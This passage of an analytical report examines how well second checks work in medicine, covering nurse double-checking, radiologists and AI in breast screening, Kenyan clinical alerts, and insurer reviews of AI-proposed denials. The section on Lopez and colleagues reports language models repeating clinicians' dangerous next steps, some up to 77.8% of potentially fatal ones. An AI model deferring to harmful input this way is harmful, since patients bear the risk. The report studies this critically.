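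A shared bias would produce this pattern. For moderately abnormal moles, about 63% of single readings were less serious than the panel's, so a majority of three readers would usually confirm the lower reading. The panel might have been too severe, but in either case the second opinions removed scattered mistakes without correcting the shared one.

Elmore and colleagues could not test what happens when the second pathologist knows the first diagnosis. This must happen often in practice, because only about half of the pathologists said they typically hide their diagnosis from the person they consult. Studies of nurses have more directly compared checking with and without knowledge of the first result.

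### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Their policies often call for "independent" double-checking, in which each nurse separately compares the medicine with the prescription. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect. A medication safety officer surveyed for *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) described a primed check as asking "can you check this morphine?" instead of "what is this?"

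Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, summarizes an observational study that she led in a children's hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to over 1,500 children. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of the doses. About 1% of these checks were truly independent, and nurses shared information in 93%. Double-checking as the nurses practised it was not associated with fewer or less serious errors. The doses that nurses didn't double-check may have differed in other ways, so the study can't rule out a small benefit, but a large one would be hard to reconcile with these results.

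The nurses had reasons for priming each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called the second check "performative at best" and attributed this partly to a lack of staff and time. Some nurses also thought the check was unnecessary when they knew the patient and the medicine. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Policies gave little guidance. Of 82 English hospital policies that Halligan and colleagues examined, 63% required the second check to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do it or why independence mattered. Two signatures satisfy such a policy even if the second nurse just heard the answer from the first.

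A doctor who confirms a diagnosis shown by a program is also doing a primed check. The obvious remedy is to separate the checks, which Westbrook's group tested in a randomized trial reported in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026). In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared sets of medicines containing planted errors. Each pair of nurses used both single checking and independent double-checking.

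The table compares the errors that pairs missed with the share they would have missed if each nurse had checked as well as when alone and their misses had been unrelated:

| | Missed by one nurse | Expected for two unrelated checks | Missed by two nurses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All nurses | 33.7% | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Less than five years' experience | 27.0% | 7.3% | 33.0% |
| More experienced | 36.8% | 13.5% | 17.5% |

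For all nurses together, putting these rates into the formula gives a correlation of about 0.49. But overlapping misses can't fully explain the results, because the less experienced nurses missed more errors when double-checking than when checking alone. Two people who miss exactly the same errors miss no more together than either would alone. Unless the difference is due to chance, which the trial couldn't exclude, these nurses must have checked less thoroughly when they knew someone else was checking too.

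Psychologists call this social loafing. The trial tested for it by comparing the same nurses working alone and as the first of two checkers. Less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when they worked alone. The apparent correlation of 0.49 therefore partly reflects errors that both nurses found hard to see, and partly errors that one of them would have caught working alone.

Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She points to a children's intensive care unit in the US that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines and had no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. Her case is strong against double-checking as nurses usually do it, but weaker against the separate checks in the trial, which cut the experienced nurses' misses by more than half. But those checks took about five minutes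 longer per set of medicines, and nurses told the researchers that checking separately was not feasible on a busy ward. The trial also had 640 chances to detect an error in 1,160 doses. On a ward where errors are much rarer, the prevalence effect would probably make both nurses less alert.

### When the program checks the doctor

A hospital can also reverse the roles, so that the doctor makes the diagnosis and a program checks it. The program isn't prone to social loafing, but it may still follow the doctor's diagnosis.

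Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight language models in 21 versions, which differed in how much they reasoned before answering. Each version first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. It then received the same description with a clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one condition, the list came from an expert and included the right diagnosis. In the other, the list omitted the right diagnosis and gave next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly recommend, some of them dangerous.

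With the expert's list, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though much of that gain may be copying, since the answer was on the list. With the misleading list, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, and the decline was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell, so these systems do not inevitably follow the doctor.

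The models were worse at avoiding harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11.1%. These figures overstate the clinician's influence, because the models would have suggested some of the harmful steps without seeing the clinician's list. Across all levels of harm, showing the models the list increased their overlap with it by about 34 percentage points for GPT-4o and by at most about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro.

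A clinician who receives a "second opinion" containing their own suggestion may take it as confirmation. The output doesn't show whether the model reached a conclusion from the case or took it from the clinician's notes. Asking the model first avoids this. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, in which the model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first.

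But if the program answers first and the doctor sees its answer, the doctor may follow the program. To avoid both problems, each has to answer before seeing the other's conclusion. The hospital must also keep the doctor's original answer, because doctors sometimes abandon a correct one after seeing the program's, as some did in the dermatology experiment.

To make the models more resistant, Lopez and colleagues also tried telling them that the clinician was uncertain, which recovered the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this reduced the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, and of mildly harmful ones from 58.4% to 21.8%. This method can't remove a bad suggestion that the model makes nearly every time.

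### Eight identical wrong answers

Some medical AI systems judge reliability mainly by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) examines a system that takes eight answers per round. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for relevant evidence and asks again. It stops as soon as all eight agree.

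On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed in the first round for 746 questions (59%). The unanimous answer was wrong for 100 of these (13.4%). On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

If the eight answers had been independent and each had been wrong 30% of the time, all eight would have been wrong on fewer than one question in 10,000. On MedQA, all eight were wrong on about 8% of all questions. The answers came from one model, so an error learned in training would appear in all of them. Repetition averages out noise, as it would for a physician who read the same file eight times, but it does not reduce bias.

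The model was small, with eight billion parameters, and a larger one would get fewer of these questions wrong. There would be fewer unanimous mistakes, but checking for unanimity would be no better at catching the mistakes that remained.

Wang and colleagues looked for a better check by having the model search for evidence against its unanimous answer and then answer again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers, depending on the test, and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A changed answer is a useful warning, but most wrong answers did not change. They combined this with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, and had the system answer only when it passed the combined check. It then answered just over half of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%, down from 13.4%. The rest would go to a clinician, which is a lot of referrals for that reduction.

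### Mixed groups of physicians and models

Physicians and language models learn in different ways, so they might fail on different cases. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians, and asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to each list up to five diagnoses per case.

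To combine the lists, the researchers converted each diagnosis to a standard medical code, so that different names for the same disease would match, and added up its points across the lists. A diagnosis earned more points the higher it ranked on a list and the more accurate the list's source was. The models received only the case description, and the physicians did not see the models' answers, so neither group's answers could influence the other's.

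Groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Adding even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally improved accuracy slightly.

Physicians and the models often failed on different cases. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and a single physician supplied it in 30% to 38% of those. Physicians left it out in 49% of cases, and the models supplied it in 31% to 51% of those.

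Their errors were different but far from unrelated. These figures imply that the physician and the model that missed the fewest diagnoses both omitted the right one in about 24% of cases. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.34 × 0.49, or about 17%. Some cases were hard for both, and Amoei and colleagues report the same pattern in breast screening, where the lesions that radiologists find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI. They also report that in the study by Zöller and colleagues, errors differed more between physicians and models than between one model and another. A hospital that wants to check a language model would therefore probably gain more variety from a physician than from a second model, if the two are similarly accurate.

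The result is good evidence for combining separate judgements, but weaker evidence for the usual human in the loop, in which the physician sees the program's answer and decides alone what to do with it. The calculation gave weight to the model's list whether or not a physician found it convincing. A correct diagnosis somewhere on a list of five also doesn't guarantee that the patient gets the right treatment. The models are also old, and if a newer one omits the right diagnosis far less often, a physician has fewer omissions to catch, and those that remain may be the hardest to catch.

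### Measuring the overlap

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure how much the clinicians' and the program's errors overlap before relying on a second check, because the overlap depends on the patients, the clinicians and the version of the program. Clinicians would record their diagnosis and plan before seeing the program's output. The program would assess the same cases, and reviewers would score both against a reference standard. The hospital would then count the cases in which neither, only one or both were wrong.

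Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

Of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 95 and the program in 75. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about seven. Both are actually wrong in 15, just over twice as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example limit, rejecting a program if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from unrelated errors, so this program would be rejected.

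A program might still be worth having as a second check even if its errors overlap with the clinician's twice as much as chance would predict. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician, who would receive the 140 cases in which only the program or only the original clinician was wrong. Suppose the second clinician settles 80% of these correctly, leaving 28 errors. If the program and the original clinician made the same mistake in each of the 15 cases they both got wrong, those cases would raise no disagreement and the total would be 43 errors. The original clinician working alone made 95, so this arrangement could cut errors by more than half.

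The limit is also hard to meet. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with truly unrelated errors and these error rates would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts judge that many files, and each would have to repeat the audit whenever the supplier substantially changed the program. The raw count of shared errors is easier to interpret, especially if the hospital also records how serious each error was. Amoei and colleagues also want a separate, stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm.

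## Combinations of checks and what they have achieved

In many breast screening programmes, including Germany's, two radiologists read each mammogram independently (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*), so that the second can catch what the first overlooks. A panel or a pair of readers arbitrates when the two disagree or when either wants to call the woman back, so that the second reading doesn't simply add false alarms. Researchers have now tried AI at several points in this procedure.

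### Two radiologists, a panel and a program

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added a program called Transpara to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 women in Germany. The program scored every mammogram from 1 to 10, and each 10 went to the consensus meeting along with the scans that either radiologist found suspicious. The radiologists saw the program's result only at that meeting. Together, the three readers found 115 cancers. From the same readings, Lehnen and colleagues worked out what smaller teams would have found:

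| Readers | Cancers found | Cases sent to the meeting | Women called back |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One radiologist (average) | 88 | 887 | 494 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and AI | 110 | 1,848 | 704 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

Adding the program to two radiologists found ten more cancers. Each additional cancer required about 86 extra discussions and 15 extra recalls. The program missed 13 cancers that a radiologist found, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The nine invasive cancers that only the program found all had a lower-risk profile. A team of one radiologist and the program would therefore have found slightly more cancers than two radiologists, but a different set.

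The last row looks perfect only because the count leaves out any cancer that all three readers missed. With longer follow-up, every row would look worse.

Double reading takes as much effort for a plainly normal mammogram as for a doubtful one. The Swedish MASAI trial instead used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. One radiologist read the scans that the program scored from 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

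*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to this procedure or to ordinary double reading. The detection rates in the table's first row come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
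|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening and before the next one. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the whole confidence interval was below that limit, so the AI procedure passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance.

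The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the share of all recorded cancers that screening found, which with AI was 6.4 of about 8 per 1,000 women. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, yet only about 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have surfaced after the trial's follow-up ended or would never have caused symptoms. Finding a cancer years early may save a life, but women whose cancers would never have caused symptoms are exposed to treatment they don't need.

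MASAI is strong evidence that a well-designed combination can match double reading with much less work. It is weaker evidence about how well people catch a program's errors, because the published rates describe the whole procedure. The German study used the same algorithm as MASAI, according to the manufacturer, and 13 of its 115 cancers scored below 10. Under the Swedish procedure, only one radiologist would have read those scans. A newer version of one such program put 93.5% of the cancers found at screening in the top category, up from 87.1% for the older version, but it put no more of the interval cancers there.

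### When a panel dismisses what only the program saw

When an AI program flags a cancer and the radiologist does not, arbitration decides whether the flag helps the woman. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Each woman had more than three years of follow-up. One arm used the original verdicts of two human readers, and in the other a Google program replaced the second reader. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to them.

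The table treats a woman as recalled before arbitration if either reader wanted to recall her:

| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Interval cancers recalled | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers of the next screening round recalled | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

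Before arbitration, the program roughly doubled the share of later cancers that the pair would have recalled, but the arbitrators dismissed most of them. They overruled the program on 93 women who had cancer or went on to develop it, including 28 with interval cancers and 52 whose cancer was found at the next screening.

The 93 decisions were not necessarily all mistakes. Warren and colleagues could compare the program's marks with the cancer's true position for 84 of the women. For 36 of them, the program had not marked the cancer correctly, so the arbitrator may have been right to dismiss the marked spot. For 24, the program had marked only the cancer, but some of these cancers may have been too faint at the time for a person to accept the mark as evidence.

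Arbitration also reduced unnecessary recalls, as intended. In the arm with AI, it spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall but also ruled out recall for about 117 women with cancer, a ratio of roughly 33 to one. After arbitration, the team with AI was about as accurate as the human team. It needed half as many readings but 53% more arbitrations. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, Warren and colleagues estimated a 40% saving in time.

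The German panel also dismissed flags from the program. It reviewed 861 cases that only the program had sent to the meeting, called back 149 of the women, and found ten cancers. Nobody yet knows how many of the other 712 women had cancer, because the study stopped at the screening result.

Another reading after arbitration can recover some dismissed cancers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which AI prompted an additional human reading after routine double reading. The additional readings found 11 more cancers, four of which had already been through arbitration. The researchers combined the live results with a simulation in which AI also cleared low-risk scans, and estimated that human readings would still fall by 19% to 31%, depending on whether three arbiters or one settled each case.

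### Warnings after the clinician has decided

A program can also wait until the clinician has written down a decision and interrupt only if it detects a problem. This addresses mistakes that no colleague would otherwise see, and the program can't influence the initial decision.

Penda Health, whose Nairobi clinics supplied the records for the Kenyan evaluation described earlier, rebuilt its AI tool along these lines in January 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. When a clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reviews the notes so far. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may open. A red alert opens by itself, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

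The check's timing and its threshold for a red alert both mattered. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Early versions raised a red alert whenever parts of the patient's history were missing, and clinicians may start to ignore a tool that interrupts so often. Penda relaxed that rule but kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

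Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits, comparing those to clinicians who had the tool with those to clinicians who didn't. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That amounts to one diagnostic error prevented for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the problems the tool flagged.

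Staff of Penda and of OpenAI, which makes the model, helped write the paper, so both organizations had an interest in a good result. The physicians judged written records, and a tool that prompts for missing details will improve the record even where the care stays the same. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

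A randomized trial then tested whether patients did better with the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The trial counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem, such as a missed diagnosis.

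After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment changed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and only 24 without it.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. They estimated that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The trial therefore showed no sign that the tool's bad advice outweighed its good advice, but it was too small to rule out rare serious harm.

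As in the earlier study, physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records more highly. Records can improve without a change in outcomes. Judging by the numbers Korom and colleagues reported, clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits, yet treatment failed for only 2% of the trial's patients. Most patients evidently recover within two weeks despite the errors that reviewers find, so even a large reduction in those errors may prevent few failures. Some of the benefit could also appear after more than 14 days, for example in patients with diabetes or high blood pressure.

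Clinicians' responses to red alerts also limited what the tool could achieve. The physician panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged that 71.6% of their responses were not clinically justified.

Running the model for the checks cost $0.04 per patient, not counting the software and training around it. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool.

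### Correcting a machine without adding new errors

In Kenya the machine corrected the clinician, but a human in the loop has to correct the machine and, by the fourth condition, do so without causing new errors. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 patient records and teaching cases. They released the evidence in stages, as doctors would have received it, and had AI systems decide at each stage what to do next. No patient received care based on the results.

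The researchers stopped each case at the system's first apparent error and then continued it several times from the same point, changing only the feedback. One version gave no feedback. Another told the system that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider. A detailed correction stated the problem, the right action and the reason. Reviewers with clinical backgrounds, who didn't know which feedback the system had received, rated what happened in 150 of these cases:

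| Feedback | Error gone at the next stage | New, unrelated safety problem within two stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection only | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Detailed correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting a decision without saying why hardly helped. A detailed correction usually removed the error, but new problems followed more often than after a rejection (by 10.5 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of cases with a detailed correction ended with the error gone, a defensible decision and no new safety problem within two stages.

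A language model wrote the corrections using the evidence available when the error occurred, the faulty decision and another model's description of what was wrong. The clinical reviewers considered 72% of the corrections valid and thought that 9% introduced a new risk. The 30.2% is evidence that a system can accept a mostly sound correction and still go wrong soon afterwards. It doesn't measure what happens when a doctor corrects an AI system, because a good clinician might write better corrections.

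Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it outdated. Claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a detailed correction and 13% after a rejection. Multiplying these shares by the rates in the table gives 6.3% and 2.6% of cases. Such claims therefore account for less than four points of the 10.5-point increase, and the rest needs another explanation.

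Some of the original "errors" may also not have been errors, since an automated judge picked them out and the clinical reviewers confirmed only 84 of the 150. Results for those 84 were similar, with 11 percentage points more new problems after a detailed correction. The reviewers often disagreed about which decisions were potentially harmful, so the exact rates are less certain than the large gap between rejection and correction.

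The finding matters more when an AI system manages a patient's care over several days than when it makes coverage decisions, where rejecting a wrong denial usually means approving the request. During ongoing care, clicking "reject" doesn't tell the system what was wrong. Even if the doctor explains the problem, they still have to check the decisions that follow. A hospital that plans for only one approval per patient will not have allowed time for this work.

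### Checking the reviewer

**Judging first.** Radiologists in the German study read each scan before seeing the program's result. Clinical reviewers in the AI audit could likewise open the model's correction only after locking their own ratings. Reviewers can still abandon a right answer afterwards, as some physicians did in the dermatology experiment. A hospital that records the first answer could send every changed answer to a third person, but this would mean more arbitration. Judging first also requires a full review of every case, so the program saves much less time than intended.

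In random blind re-review, an organization draws finished decisions at random, hides the verdict and the patient's outcome, and has another reviewer decide each case again. Arbitration then settles the disagreements. Unlike appeals, a random sample can include approvals and uncontested denials. If re-review finds 20 errors in 400 denials, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%.

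In the AI audit, decisions that led to sharp disagreement or a dispute went to senior physicians, who also rechecked a random 10% of the rest. In 2.0% of these rechecks, they changed the verdict on whether the decision was unacceptable or potentially unsafe. They could see the earlier ratings and the reasons for them, so the true share of mistakes may have been higher.

Re-reviewing a sample of decisions mainly measures errors and protects few patients directly. If a hospital rechecks 10% of decisions and the second reviewer catches half the errors in that sample, the hospital corrects 5% of all errors, and only if the recheck happens before the decisions take effect.

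**Cases with known answers.** An organization can test reviewers by planting cases whose answers it has already established, so the check doesn't depend on a second reviewer's judgement, as re-review does. Researchers used this method when they added 100 mammograms to a clinic's normal workload. An insurer could plant files that contain a wrongful denial and stop each one before it reached a patient. Including sound denials would also measure false alarms.

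A few planted cases give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's miss rate. A reviewer who misses six of 20 has a measured miss rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. Planting more cases narrows the interval but takes reviewers' time away from real patients and, because of the prevalence effect, may make reviewers more alert than usual. The organization would therefore do better to spread the planted cases over months and pool the results of many reviewers.

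**Override rates and review time.** Software can record how often reviewers reject its output and how long they spend on each file at almost no cost. The override rate counts good and bad overrides together, however. Suppose three reviewers each handle 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong, and each overrides 600:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
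|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Discerning | 450 | 150 | 200 |
| Middling | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| Overrides at random | 30 | 570 | 1,040 |

All three have an override rate of 6%, but one removes more than half of the errors, another leaves the total unchanged and the third more than doubles it. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the machine may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

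In the Kenyan trial, clinicians ignored 232 of the 1,000 red alerts entirely, but the panel considered 716 responses unjustified. A count of ignored alerts would therefore have missed at least 484 unjustified responses from clinicians who had followed the advice in part or in full.

A very short review time, such as an average of 1.2 seconds per denial, can reveal that nobody read the file, but a longer time doesn't show that the reviewer reached the right answer. Review times and override rates are more useful for detecting possible problems than for scoring reviewers. If a physician's override rate suddenly drops or time per file halves, the insurer can re-review a random sample of that physician's decisions. Setting a target for either measure would encourage reviewers to override needlessly or leave files open.

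### Letting AI approve and people deny

Mello and colleagues propose that insurers use AI to approve straightforward requests and have a medical professional decide the more complex ones without an AI-written summary of the file or a recommendation to deny. Insurers would have to attest that they work this way. Mello and colleagues propose this because they worry about the summaries, and they accept that it will save less time.

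It has clear advantages for patients. Most requests are approved anyway, so many patients would get a quick answer, and a program could not deny care by itself.

Even when the summary is hidden, reviewers know that the program found a reason for doubt if the insurer sends them only the requests that software could not approve. The insurer could weaken this signal by adding some straightforward requests to the same queue without labelling them. Those requests would also show how often reviewers deny care that the program would have approved.

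Withholding the program's advice also reduces accuracy if the advice is good, as it mostly was in the dermatology experiment. The advice may be less reliable for coverage decisions, particularly if an insurer has trained its program on past denials. A compromise would be to show reviewers the summary only after they have recorded a decision and their reasons, and to send any later change from approval to denial to someone else.

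Mello and colleagues also want insurers to monitor more than speed and denial rates. This is necessary under their proposal because no person would see the requests that the program approved. An insurer can attest to how it intends to work, but someone has to check actual files to find out whether reviewers received them without a summary and decided them correctly.

### A worked example of three layers

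Suppose an insurer's software proposes 1,000 denials, 200 of them wrong. A physician reviews them all and catches 40% of the wrongful ones, leaving 120. A second physician, who can't see the first one's verdict or the software's, reviews the remaining denials and catches half of the wrongful ones, leaving 60. The insurer then reverses 9% of these on appeal, which is the share of all Medicare Advantage denials that insurers reversed on appeal in 2024. About 55 patients still go without care they should have received.

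These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the requests that reviewers wrongly approve. Suppose that each physician also approves 5% of the requests that should have been denied:

| Stage | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals | Total errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software alone | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| After the first physician | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| After the second physician | 60 | 78 | 138 |
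| After appeals, if they reverse only wrongful denials | 55 | 78 | 133 |
| After appeals, if they also reverse 9% of correct denials | 55 | 143 | 198 |

In the last row, the insurer makes almost as many errors as the software did alone, but wrongful denials have fallen by nearly three-quarters. Most of the remaining errors cost money instead of withholding care. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the services involved, since an unnecessary operation can also injure a patient.

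The first physician carries out 1,000 reviews and the second carries out 880. At ten minutes each, the 1,880 reviews take about 313 hours. The second physician's reviews take 147 of those hours, prevent 60 wrongful denials and add 38 wrongful approvals.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most. Here the wrongful approvals exclude any that appeals add:

| Change | Wrongful denials left | Wrongful approvals |
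|---|---:|---:|
| None | 55 | 78 |
| No second physician | 109 | 40 |
| First physician signs every proposed denial | 91 | 40 |
| Second physician catches 40% of the rest | 66 | 78 |
| Second physician catches 30% of the rest | 76 | 78 |
| Appeals reverse 21% of wrongful denials | 47 | 78 |
| Software wrong in 50 cases instead of 200 | 14 | 93 |

The original assumption that the second physician catches half of the remaining errors is generous. If both physicians are equally skilled, the second catches 40% of those errors only when their misses are unrelated, and 30% when the misses have a correlation of 0.25. To catch half, the second physician would need something extra, such as a specialist's knowledge or a call to the patient's doctor.

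The assumption about appeals may be too pessimistic, since insurers reversed 21% of the wrongful refusals of prior authorization in the inspector general's 2019 sample. Even at that rate, appeals would correct only 13 of the 60 remaining errors. A second review does more than a better appeals process for patients who would never appeal.

The most accurate software makes 50 wrongful denials instead of 200. The three layers leave only 14 of these, but the physicians wrongly approve 93 requests, so total errors rise from 50 to 107. An insurer with such software might reserve the second review for expensive or risky treatments, or have a third physician settle each disagreement before the denial changes.

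These figures cover only proposed denials. If the software also approved 9,000 requests and 2% of those approvals were wrong, there would be another 180 errors, which none of the three layers would examine. A random sample of 450 approvals would include about nine of them. Checking the sample would correct few errors, but the insurer could use the results to estimate how many wrong approvals it was missing.

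## Whether the human reviewer should stay, and for what purpose

In the worked example, review and appeals cut wrongful denials from 50 to 14 but raised total errors from 50 to 107 when the insurer used its most accurate software. Some doctors and investors would remove the reviewer from decisions like these. Others would keep a person for reasons besides accuracy. A third group objects to relying on any reviewer until the institution shows that the review works.

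### Removing the reviewer where AI is more accurate

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece by Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, with Abe Baker-Butler and the investors Vinod and Neal Khosla. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some of these tasks alone by 2030.

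The argument for removing the doctor from the loop rests on three assumptions: AI alone is more accurate than doctors at the task, doctors who can change the AI's answers make them worse on balance, and the tests showing this predict what happens to patients. If all three are true, keeping the doctor in the loop harms patients.

The best-known evidence that people make good answers worse is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled over 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination falls at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores. The combination did better than the better partner alone when that partner was the person, and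 worse when it was the AI.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents search for new experiments and add them to a running analysis, estimates the gap at 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The two ranges overlap, so the gap may not have grown.

Both analyses set a demanding standard by comparing the combination with whichever partner turned out to be better. A hospital has to know in advance which one will be better for its own patients. Picking the higher of two measured scores also tends to overstate the better partner's performance, because part of its lead may be luck.

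People might also do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and found that most never told participants whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the studies that did, and explanations from the AI helped only when participants also got this feedback. These comparisons are between studies, so something else could explain the difference. Doctors also don't reliably get such feedback.

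In medicine, the evidence is less one-sided. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, but they called the evidence highly uncertain. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues analyzed 52 healthcare studies and found that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

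### A trial designed to make the pair work

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 hardly helped physicians. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on that result in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They instructed GPT-4 to compare its own diagnoses with the physician's, point out disagreements, criticize both sets of diagnoses and invite discussion.

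Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers randomly assigned groups of physicians either to see the AI's answer first or to answer alone and then revise. Two physicians who didn't know where an answer came from scored it on a 19-point scale covering the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

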